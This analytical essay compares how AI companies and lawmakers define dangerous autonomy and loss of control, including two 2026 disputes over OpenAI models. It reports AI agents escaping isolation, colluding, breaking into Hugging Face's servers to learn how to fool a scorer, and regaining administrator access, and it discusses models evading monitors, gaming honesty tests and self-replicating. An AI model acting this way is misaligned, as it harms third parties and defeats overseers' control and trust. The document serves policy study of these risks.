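Safety testers usually have to assume that attackers will put more effort into elicitation than they did themselves. A criminal group with a stolen model might spend months on it, while the developer's testers had a few weeks.

Google argues that AI research is different because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into it than Google does, so its own daily work is the most thorough test available of whether a model speeds up research. If Google's researchers, with its computing power and agent software, cannot make faster progress with a model, someone who stole the model probably could not either. Since version 3.0, Google has allowed itself to judge the two research levels partly by its own rate of progress, alongside ordinary tests.

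This addresses the elicitation problem well, at least for the acceleration level. It also avoids the difficulty Anthropic had when Claude Opus 4.6 saturated its autonomy tests, because a company always has more research to do.

The argument is weaker for the automation level, because Google will find out whether a model can replace a team only if it lets the model do all of that team's work. A company has many reasons to keep its researchers even if it could manage without them. The assumption about effort could also fail, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate research too. If one of them learned to get more out of a comparable model, anyone judging by Google's pace would underestimate what the model could do.

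Outsiders also cannot see Google's rate of progress. Anthropic at least let METR study its internal data, but Google says only that it may involve outside experts where appropriate.

### Stealth as a tracked level

Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, merged AI research and misalignment into one domain. It also introduced tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical levels and concern harm that is "significant" but not "severe". The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness repeats instrumental reasoning level 1 almost word for word, while Google dropped instrumental reasoning level 2.

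Unlike its predecessor in version 3.0, the new level triggers a response from Google when a model reaches it. Google then periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including from use inside the company. If the internal risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies required. The threshold is based on ability, but Google can excuse a model from further safeguards because of its propensity, which lets it treat a reliably honest model differently from a deceptive one. However, a model at this level is, by definition, good at working out its situation and getting round oversight. It may recognise a test of its honesty and act honestly in order to pass, so evidence about its propensity is least reliable at the level where Google proposes to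 use it.

The ranking is also odd because a model that was excellent at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at research would never reach either critical level in the merged domain. Both levels concern AI research, and Google places a model that might significantly undermine human control below them.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels because they bring in safeguards earlier. But it calls the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would determine whether a model had reached that level. Phuong and colleagues' 16 tests are obvious candidates, but Google cites their paper in version 3.1 only as a reference on safety cases and does not specify how many of the tests a model would have to pass.

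No level in version 3.1 is about a model that can pay to run copies of itself. Such a model might reach the cyber level if it broke into servers, or the manipulation level if it deceived people on a large enough scale, but it would reach neither if it earned money through freelance work and rented servers honestly.

Version 3.1 still appears to be current. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press article from late September, describes the tracked levels and the stricter security standard that version introduced. Google has promised to review the framework at least once a year.

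A week after that article, Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The restriction does not by itself show that Argon had reached a research or stealth level, because Google might have been worried about a different danger, such as cyberattacks. Version 3.1 also allows Google to give a model to a small number of trusted testers without first assessing it against the levels, provided that the responsible body inside the company would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached one.

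## Loss of control in law and in other companies' policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google define dangerous autonomy mainly by what a model can do. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have mostly defined the outcome they want to prevent, people losing control of a model, and have left companies to work out which abilities could cause it. Defining the outcome covers routes that nobody has thought of yet. But testers cannot make people lose control of a model to see whether it is possible, so somebody still has to identify the abilities that could lead to it and design tests for them.

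### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

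The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires every signatory to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.

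The definition does not specify which humans must lose control, so a literal reading excludes a stolen model that the thief controls. The code's sections on cyberattacks and weapons would cover some of what the thief might do, but not, for example, ordinary fraud on a large scale.

Abilities appear in an appendix, as possible sources of risk. The code lists 14 capabilities for signatories to consider, along with propensities and what it calls affordances, which are features of how a company sets up and releases a model. The four lines that developers have used are spread unevenly across these lists:

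| Line | Nearest entries in the code | Type of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Self-replicating, self-improving or modifying its own environment | Capability |
| Resource acquisition | "Power-seeking"; access to computing power | Propensity; affordance |
| Task completion | Operating autonomously; long-horizon planning; learning new tasks | Capability |
| AI research automation | Automating AI research and development | Capability |

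Resource acquisition is the only one of the four that is not listed as a separate capability. A signatory could assess all 14 listed capabilities without asking whether its model can earn money, although the list is not meant to be complete. Autonomy appears twice, as the ability to operate autonomously and as an affordance, the level of human oversight.

The code leaves each signatory to decide how much of any capability is too much. Under the measures reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory must define and justify its own risk tiers and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Two companies could therefore set very different limits and both comply, but each has to explain its choice to the EU's AI Office, which can compare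 them.

The rules for testing are more specific. Signatories must at least match the elicitation effort of the attackers they are worried about, take steps against sandbagging, and usually bring in independent evaluators. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. That may be enough to run a set of software tasks, but not to observe whether a model could support itself for a year.

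### California's definition

California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports, took effect in January 2026. It puts numbers on the harm. According to the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

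- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or that, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The clause on crime lets California use existing criminal law instead of writing a new list of things AI systems must not do. It also covers agents that haven't escaped human control. If a criminal started an extortion campaign and left an agent to run it, the agent's conduct would count even though it was obeying its user. However, crimes such as theft and murder usually depend on the offender's intent, so a court would have to decide what intent means for a model, or whether to ignore intent altogether.

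The clause on crime covers a model's conduct only if no person meaningfully supervises it, a condition that most companies' autonomy thresholds don't include.

The single-incident requirement fits a power cut or an explosion better than the slow harms that evaluators associate with self-sustaining agents. Suppose thousands of copies of a model steal $110,000 from each of 10,000 people over a year. The total of $1.1 billion is above the limit, but it is unclear under the act whether this is one incident or 10,000.

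SB 53 also uses computing power, not autonomy, to decide which models it covers. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The Qwen model that spread from server to server in Palisade's experiment is almost certainly outside the act, because it has only 27 billion parameters. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a model of that size would have to read about 620 trillion tokens to reach the limit, far more than developers are known to use. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

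### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

California, like the EU, lets developers choose their own thresholds. A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then comply with that framework. Because its own wording becomes legally binding, the developer has an incentive to keep it vague.

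The company can still change the wording. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. It can therefore replace a threshold that its models are about to cross, as long as it explains why. A ban on changes would probably have been worse, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have often rewritten their thresholds for defensible reasons.

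AI research automation is not among the three kinds of conduct in the definition, so a company whose models doubled the pace of its research would not meet the definition for that reason alone. The doubling would matter under SB 53 if it made one of the listed harms foreseeable, or if the company's own framework set it as a threshold. Large developers must also assess catastrophic risks from using models internally, which is where research automation happens, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must send the state a summary of these assessments, normally every three months, but the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

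SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. One type of incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The act does not define loss of control, although a definition matters most in this clause.

If a model copies its weights to a server outside the company and nobody is hurt, neither the clause on loss of control nor the one on unauthorised access to weights applies, because both require death or injury. The developer would have to report the escape only if the model had deceived the developer to subvert its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model left through a security gap without deceiving anyone, the developer might never report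 it. I think this is a serious omission, because a harmless escape is the warning regulators would most want.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The act does not include catastrophic risk or loss of control in that review.

### New York's version

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" and set a different threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

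The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the limit of 50 people and the clauses on unsupervised crime and evading control. Its list of reportable incidents also repeats the undefined term "loss of control". New York applies the definition differently, however. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it did. They must also describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. A repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

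Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that policymakers must act without an "actionable, shared understanding" of what loss of control means. Its summary of the problem, in *All Governances Papers*, mentions both California's SB 53 and the EU code. Their definitions overlap, but the EU's describes a condition that people might be in, with or without an accident, while California's describes something a model does. California's also attaches legal consequences mostly when the harm is very large or someone is hurt.

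### OpenAI's three tiers

A company that operates in both California and the EU needs a policy that satisfies both definitions. OpenAI tried to write one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also remains in force, and the company notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

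OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines Europe's and California's. It covers the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, as in Europe, and a model evading the controls of a developer or user, as in California. It also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which California lists separately from evading control. As a result, OpenAI counts an agent that carries out extortion on a criminal's orders as a loss of control, even if the criminal could stop it at any time.

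Some of the original wording has changed. OpenAI's definition of severe harm mentions more than 50 deaths, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An accident that seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody would qualify under SB 53 but would not fit OpenAI's example. OpenAI's list of causes includes self-improvement twice but omits self-replication and power-seeking, which are both on the EU's list.

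To turn this definition into something it can assess, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability:

| Tier | Skill at tasks | Concealment | Acquiring resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not as well as an expert | Deceives in narrow scenarios when heavily prompted | Not mentioned |
| 2 | Has about the same impact as an expert on complex, sustained work | Reliably evades detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning | Not mentioned |
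| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control | Can gain resources "against active countermeasures" |

The tiers combine two of the approaches described earlier. The skill column resembles a time horizon, but isn't measured in hours, and the concealment column resembles Google's stealth level. The combination is well suited to a threat model in which an agent tries to sabotage its developer's research. The agent would need the skill to make a subtle change and the ability to hide it, and with only one of these it would probably fail or get caught.

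Combining skill and concealment works less well for a model with uneven abilities. Suppose a model outperforms experts at most projects but is very bad at deception. Its skill belongs in tier 3 and its concealment in tier 1, and OpenAI gives no rule for such a case. If a model needs both abilities to reach a tier, this one stays in tier 1 even though it might be able to automate much of AI research. Someone who stole the model could also use it to run a long criminal campaign, since it would no longer have a developer's monitors to deceive.

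Resource acquisition appears only in the top tier, as an example of what a tier 3 model might do. The wording is better than in most definitions because it includes the opposition that a system trying to survive alone would face. But there is little reason to expect a model to gain this ability only once it outperforms the best experts at most things. Criminals hide money from banks and the police without being the world's best at anything else, and a model could plausibly do the same while its general skills were still in tier 2.

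A developer also can't confirm Tier 3 by watching a model, because the tier begins where monitoring stops being reliable. It can only find that it can no longer rule the tier out. OpenAI says that, out of caution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence, and that rule is sensible here. A model's tier will therefore depend partly on how good the company's monitors are, as with Google's former second level for instrumental reasoning.

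OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except those for AI self-improvement risks, and warns that they may change substantially. The public document does not list separate safeguards for each tier or forecast when a model will reach the next one. The EU code requires both, so they may be in the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office. Publicly, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it does not state that level for loss of control.

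### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's policy also shows the influence of these laws. The first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) had capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft used "advanced autonomy" to mean completing expert-level tasks, including AI research, without supervision. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added loss of control and harmful manipulation, the two risks on the EU's list of four that the first version lacked.

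Microsoft kept advanced autonomy as a separate threshold when it added loss of control. In principle, it can therefore record that a model works very well alone without also judging how well the model hides things. OpenAI's tiers make this difficult. In both versions of its policy, Microsoft first monitors leading indicators, which show whether a model might be close to a high-risk capability, and then assesses the capability in more depth.

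Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) is narrower. It has a threshold for automated AI research but no separate one for self-replication or gaining resources. A model reaches the threshold when it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. This sets the threshold very late, because a model that made researchers five times as productive would still be below it if some of the work needed them. In 2025, Amazon assessed its Nova Premier model across the framework's three areas of risk, using automated benchmarks, attacks by expert testers and studies of how much the model helps people.

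Meta set no autonomy threshold in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It started from catastrophic outcomes and kept those that met criteria much like the ones OpenAI adopted two months later. Meta still considered autonomy as part of other threats, and one of its cyber scenarios was the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. A model that could support itself but could not cause one of the listed outcomes would therefore not cross any threshold.

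Meta now has less freedom to leave autonomy out of its framework. It has not signed the EU code, but California's SB 53 applies to any large developer that trains a model above the computing threshold, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. A framework that covers only weapons and cyberattacks would therefore be hard to defend as complete.

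xAI took the most unusual approach. In its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025), it addressed loss of control through a test of honesty called MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI's condition for deploying a model was that it should lie less than half of the time on this test. This has the merit of being a number that outsiders can check. But it measures a propensity, not autonomy. A model could be completely honest and still able to copy itself, earn money and run for months, and it would pass. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass too.

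Crossing the threshold also had no clear consequence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' policies, notes that xAI did not define how it makes deployment decisions. xAI argued that a model's expected benefits might outweigh a risk identified by a benchmark. Every company weighs benefits to some extent, but a threshold that the company can override in this way is closer to a warning than to an if-then commitment.

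### The Shanghai framework

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 as a non-binding template for other developers. Each risk has a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, which marks an unacceptable level of risk. Assessors judge where a model falls relative to these lines by considering the setting in which it will run, the source of the threat and the capabilities that would enable the harm. The same model could therefore be rated differently in different settings.

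Loss of control is one of the framework's main areas. In a technical report published with the framework, the laboratory tested models for self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, deception and collusion between AI systems, as well as for misuse. No model crossed a red line. Most models stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models crossed it.

The Shanghai tests included self-replication even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped using it as a trigger for stronger safeguards by then. It may be best used as a yellow line, a warning that a model has one fewer obstacle to surviving outside its developer's control.

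### The 2024 red lines

The idea of red lines for autonomy had already brought Chinese and Western scientists together. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on five limits for AI systems. One concerned help with weapons of mass destruction. The other four bear on autonomy:

- **Replication or improvement:** no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
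- **Power-seeking:** no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The statement is the closest thing to a shared international definition of dangerous autonomy, and it covers most of the topics that companies and lawmakers later divided between them. It is a set of prohibitions, whereas companies usually allow a capability that crosses their threshold once safeguards are in place.

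Three of the four lines limit what a system is able to do, but the line on power-seeking limits what it does. A model that could accumulate money and servers would not cross that line until it did so, and the word "unduly" leaves room for an agent that earns money for its owner.

The replication line has the opposite problem, because it is easy to cross. Pan and colleagues took their phrase "self-replicating red line" from this debate, and their agents copied themselves. It is debatable whether the agents did so without human approval and assistance, since the researchers told them to replicate and supplied the machine. Palisade's Qwen agent had much less help, because it had to break into each server itself. If the line is about ability, an open-weight model that anyone can download has probably crossed it.

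The part about improvement conflicts even more directly with what developers are doing. A system that can build an equal or better successor without human help is close to the fully automated researcher that OpenAI is trying to build. The line forbids a system from being able to do this work without approval, so OpenAI would not meet it just by approving the work and supervising it closely.

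## Two disputes over whether OpenAI's models had crossed an autonomy line

In 2026, critics twice accused OpenAI of crossing a line in its Preparedness Framework without doing what the framework required. The first dispute was about the wording of a rule, and the model involved had harmed nobody. The second followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company. Both disputes were partly about long-range autonomy, an ability for which OpenAI has never set a threshold.

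### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company launched with a High rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model deserved this rating but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main hacking tests.

Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. These should catch a model that deceives staff, hides its abilities or sabotages research. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had launched the model without these safeguards, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The claim also raised a legal question, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow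 their own frameworks.

OpenAI based its defence on a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It conceded there that the framework's wording is ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards are necessary "for any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity", which is how the critics read it. OpenAI wrote that it had meant the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

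The narrower rule makes sense given what OpenAI was worried about, a model stealing its own weights or sabotaging research. A model that can hack but loses track of its plan after an hour would probably fail at both. But the critics' reading fits the framework better. The framework already lets OpenAI make this argument in the report on its misalignment safeguards, and that provision would be pointless if a model's lack of autonomy excused OpenAI from writing the report. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the wording.

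Documents from before the launch, such as a record of how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had understood the rule, could have settled what OpenAI meant. A regulator might be able to demand these. Nolan reports that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the system card contains evidence that supports both answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking problems after tens of hours. In OpenAI's simulated networks, the model succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 attack scenarios, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks.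 In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and the testers had to restart it.

OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no threshold for one. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. A better test would have put the model in a replica of OpenAI's research network, with the usual monitoring, and measured how often it could sabotage a project over several days without help. The result would have been convincing only if OpenAI had set the pass mark beforehand.

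OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had not seen evidence of it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, the model would have needed the safeguards under either reading.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

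Five months later, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see how much the models were capable of. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated from the others and from the internet.

On 8 July, some of the agents began exchanging messages and reached the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that had joined these exchanges by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

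The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to parts of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

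OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, when an alert flagged agents that were by then breaking into its own research systems. It linked them to the Hugging Face incident the next day, stopped the tests and announced its involvement on 21 July. Agents had therefore acted outside their assigned tasks for about 11 days with no person directing them. No single agent worked for the whole period, because OpenAI started them in batches and many runs ended early on 12 July.

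In late May, an internal team had already noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it.

### What the agents were after

Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the hacking, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would reject a string obtained by cheating.

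METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the string, so the attack gained the agents nothing. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part. One hesitated because it had no authorisation to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent told it to. But METR found 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in.

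OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and concludes that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. OpenAI blames several tendencies that training had encouraged, including cheating for a higher score, persisting with hopeless tasks and cooperating with other agents. It also found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it gave them the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ordinary use by customers, but not about a stolen copy.

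METR's investigation was independent but narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. The two organisations had agreed on seven questions, none of which covered whether the models had crossed a threshold. METR also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

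### The incident under six definitions

The verdicts in this table concern only what the agents did. The last column covers what they might have been able to do.

| Definition | Verdict | What happened | What the agents might have been able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Not met | OpenAI started the agents, and its account describes none of them copying its own weights | Unknown; older models have installed other models on the easier targets in Palisade's experiment |
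| Resource acquisition | Met | Agents took over other people's accounts and servers, though they earned no money | Unknown whether they could have kept running after OpenAI withdrew its processors |
| Long task completion | Unclear | Agents worked for days, but nobody has measured how long the attack would take a person | One agent alone might have achieved much less |
| AI research automation | Not met | The agents were trying to pass a hacking test, not to improve AI | Not tested |
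| Long-range autonomy | Met | With no person directing them, agents carried out a long attack on systems that OpenAI calls hardened | Possibly serious damage, if they had been trying to cause it |
| Loss of control | Unclear | Agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for days, but OpenAI could stop the tests once it knew | Their administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems might have helped them resist |

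The "met" verdicts are stronger evidence about ability than the "not met" verdicts. An agent that breaks into a server has shown that it can, but an agent that never copied itself may have had no reason to, since copying would not have helped these agents pass their test.

These agents meet a broad definition of resource acquisition, but not one like METR's, which requires a system to keep itself running. Their models ran on OpenAI's processors throughout, and the agents used the servers they broke into for finding information and launching further attacks.

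The verdict on long-range autonomy is the most important in the table, because OpenAI had defended itself in February by citing the lack of it. The definition refers to High threat models, which for cybersecurity include automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". That seems to meet the definition, unless perhaps it requires one agent to do this alone.

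METR found that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. A time horizon measures what a model does on one task at a time, so it would miss much of this cooperation. Someone who stole the weights and had enough processors could also run hundreds of copies, so a threshold based on a single agent would understate the danger.

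Whether the incident counts as loss of control is unclear because the definitions disagree. The EU's definition depends on whether people could still control the model. OpenAI could shut it down, but only after failing to notice the attack for more than a week. California's SB 53 refers to a model evading its developer's control, which describes the incident better, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires much greater harm than anyone has reported here. OpenAI wrote that current capabilities present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", without calling this incident one.

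### The Critical line

Critics also argued that the attack had taken OpenAI past its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which should have halted further development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that threshold:

- It can find unknown vulnerabilities "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
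- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the line, and Calvin of Encode thought so too. But Johnston acknowledged it was unclear whether the vulnerabilities covered "all severity levels", since the attack might not have included the most serious kind.

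His doubt affects only the first route. The second route requires no particular severity, and the incident comes close to meeting it. Nobody gave the agents even the high-level goal of attacking Hugging Face, which they chose as a means of passing a test. OpenAI could still reply that the agents' strategy was not new enough, or that Hugging Face was not a hardened target in the sense OpenAI had meant, since the attack began partly with login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. But OpenAI's technical report uses the word "hardened", which would make the second reply harder to defend.

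OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical, saying only that it was conducting a thorough review. On 7 August, it announced that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not name the research model behind most of the attack in that announcement. It also said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a forthcoming model that had not been involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the later technical report, another model in Astra's family had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

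The incident also reopened the February dispute. Johnston said the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. Both conditions in the rule, as OpenAI itself read it, now appeared to hold. OpenAI might still argue that a test is not a large-scale internal deployment and so does not require the safeguards. That reading would exempt some of the company's riskiest work, because a test with tens of thousands of agents can do as much damage as a deployment.

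### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI took strong measures without saying the research model had crossed a threshold. On 25 July, the day Fortune published the criticism, it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. It later paused training for about two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model during the incident because it had underestimated what the model could do.

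For that one model, the critics got much of what a Critical rating would have required, but no ruling on whether the threshold applied, so the incident set no precedent for the next model. In both disputes, the definitions were fairly precise about the harm they were meant to prevent but did not specify which test would show that a model had met them. OpenAI wrote the rules, decided whether its models had met them, and would have borne the consequences of a stricter verdict. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

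OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts specifies who must act and when more precisely than its thresholds do. If its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

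## Why one definition does not fit every danger

The attack on Hugging Face met some definitions of dangerous autonomy and not others, because the people who wrote them feared different things. The table compares the main company definitions in use at the end of November 2026, from OpenAI's two frameworks, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's framework.

| Definition | Harm feared | Ability named | Baseline | Test | What follows |
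|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARA (OpenAI) | Copies that commit crimes and resist shutdown | Surviving, replicating and gaining resources | None | Separate steps only | OpenAI starts tracking it |
| Long-range autonomy (OpenAI) | An attack that no person directs | Carrying out a long sequence of actions | None | No robust test | A report on misalignment safeguards, if the model is High elsewhere |
| Self-improvement, High (OpenAI) | The start of an acceleration in AI research | Acting as an assistant to every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Automated tests and expert judgement | Security controls |
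| Automated research (Anthropic) | New threats arriving very quickly | Replacing the research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | Progress without significant help from AI | Trends across models and staff judgement | Planned safety work and public risk reports |
| Acceleration and automation (Google) | Society losing its ability to manage AI | Speeding up AI progress, or replacing "any team" | "Historical rates"; Google's own teams | Google's own progress, and tests | Stronger security and a safety case |
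| Stealth (Google) | A model undermining human control | Understanding its situation and evading basic oversight | None | None named | Periodic risk assessments |
| Loss of control (OpenAI) | People unable to direct, modify or shut down a model | None in the definition; three tiers, mostly exploratory | None | Evaluations and outside evidence | No deployment above an acceptable level of risk |

### The abilities do not nest

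One threshold would be enough if the abilities always came in the same order, so that a model with a more advanced ability also had all the less advanced ones. Developers could then place every model on a single scale and set the threshold at one point on it.

OpenAI used to give autonomy a single score. In the GPT-4o system card, that score covered the model's ability to steal its own weights, improve itself and acquire resources. The test tasks included writing software to help with a fraud and loading an open-source model through a cloud account. GPT-4o fell short of the Medium level, so OpenAI rated it Low. A single score works for a model that is weak in all of these abilities, but if a model is excellent at research and very bad at renting servers, the score either understates its research ability or overstates its other abilities.

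A simple computer worm can copy itself to thousands of machines by repeating one method that its author wrote into it, but it cannot do research. By contrast, a system that did all of a company's research inside the company's data centre would never have to rent a server, because the company would give it processors, accounts and passwords. If it tried to rent one, it might fail the identity check, as the models in RepliBench did.

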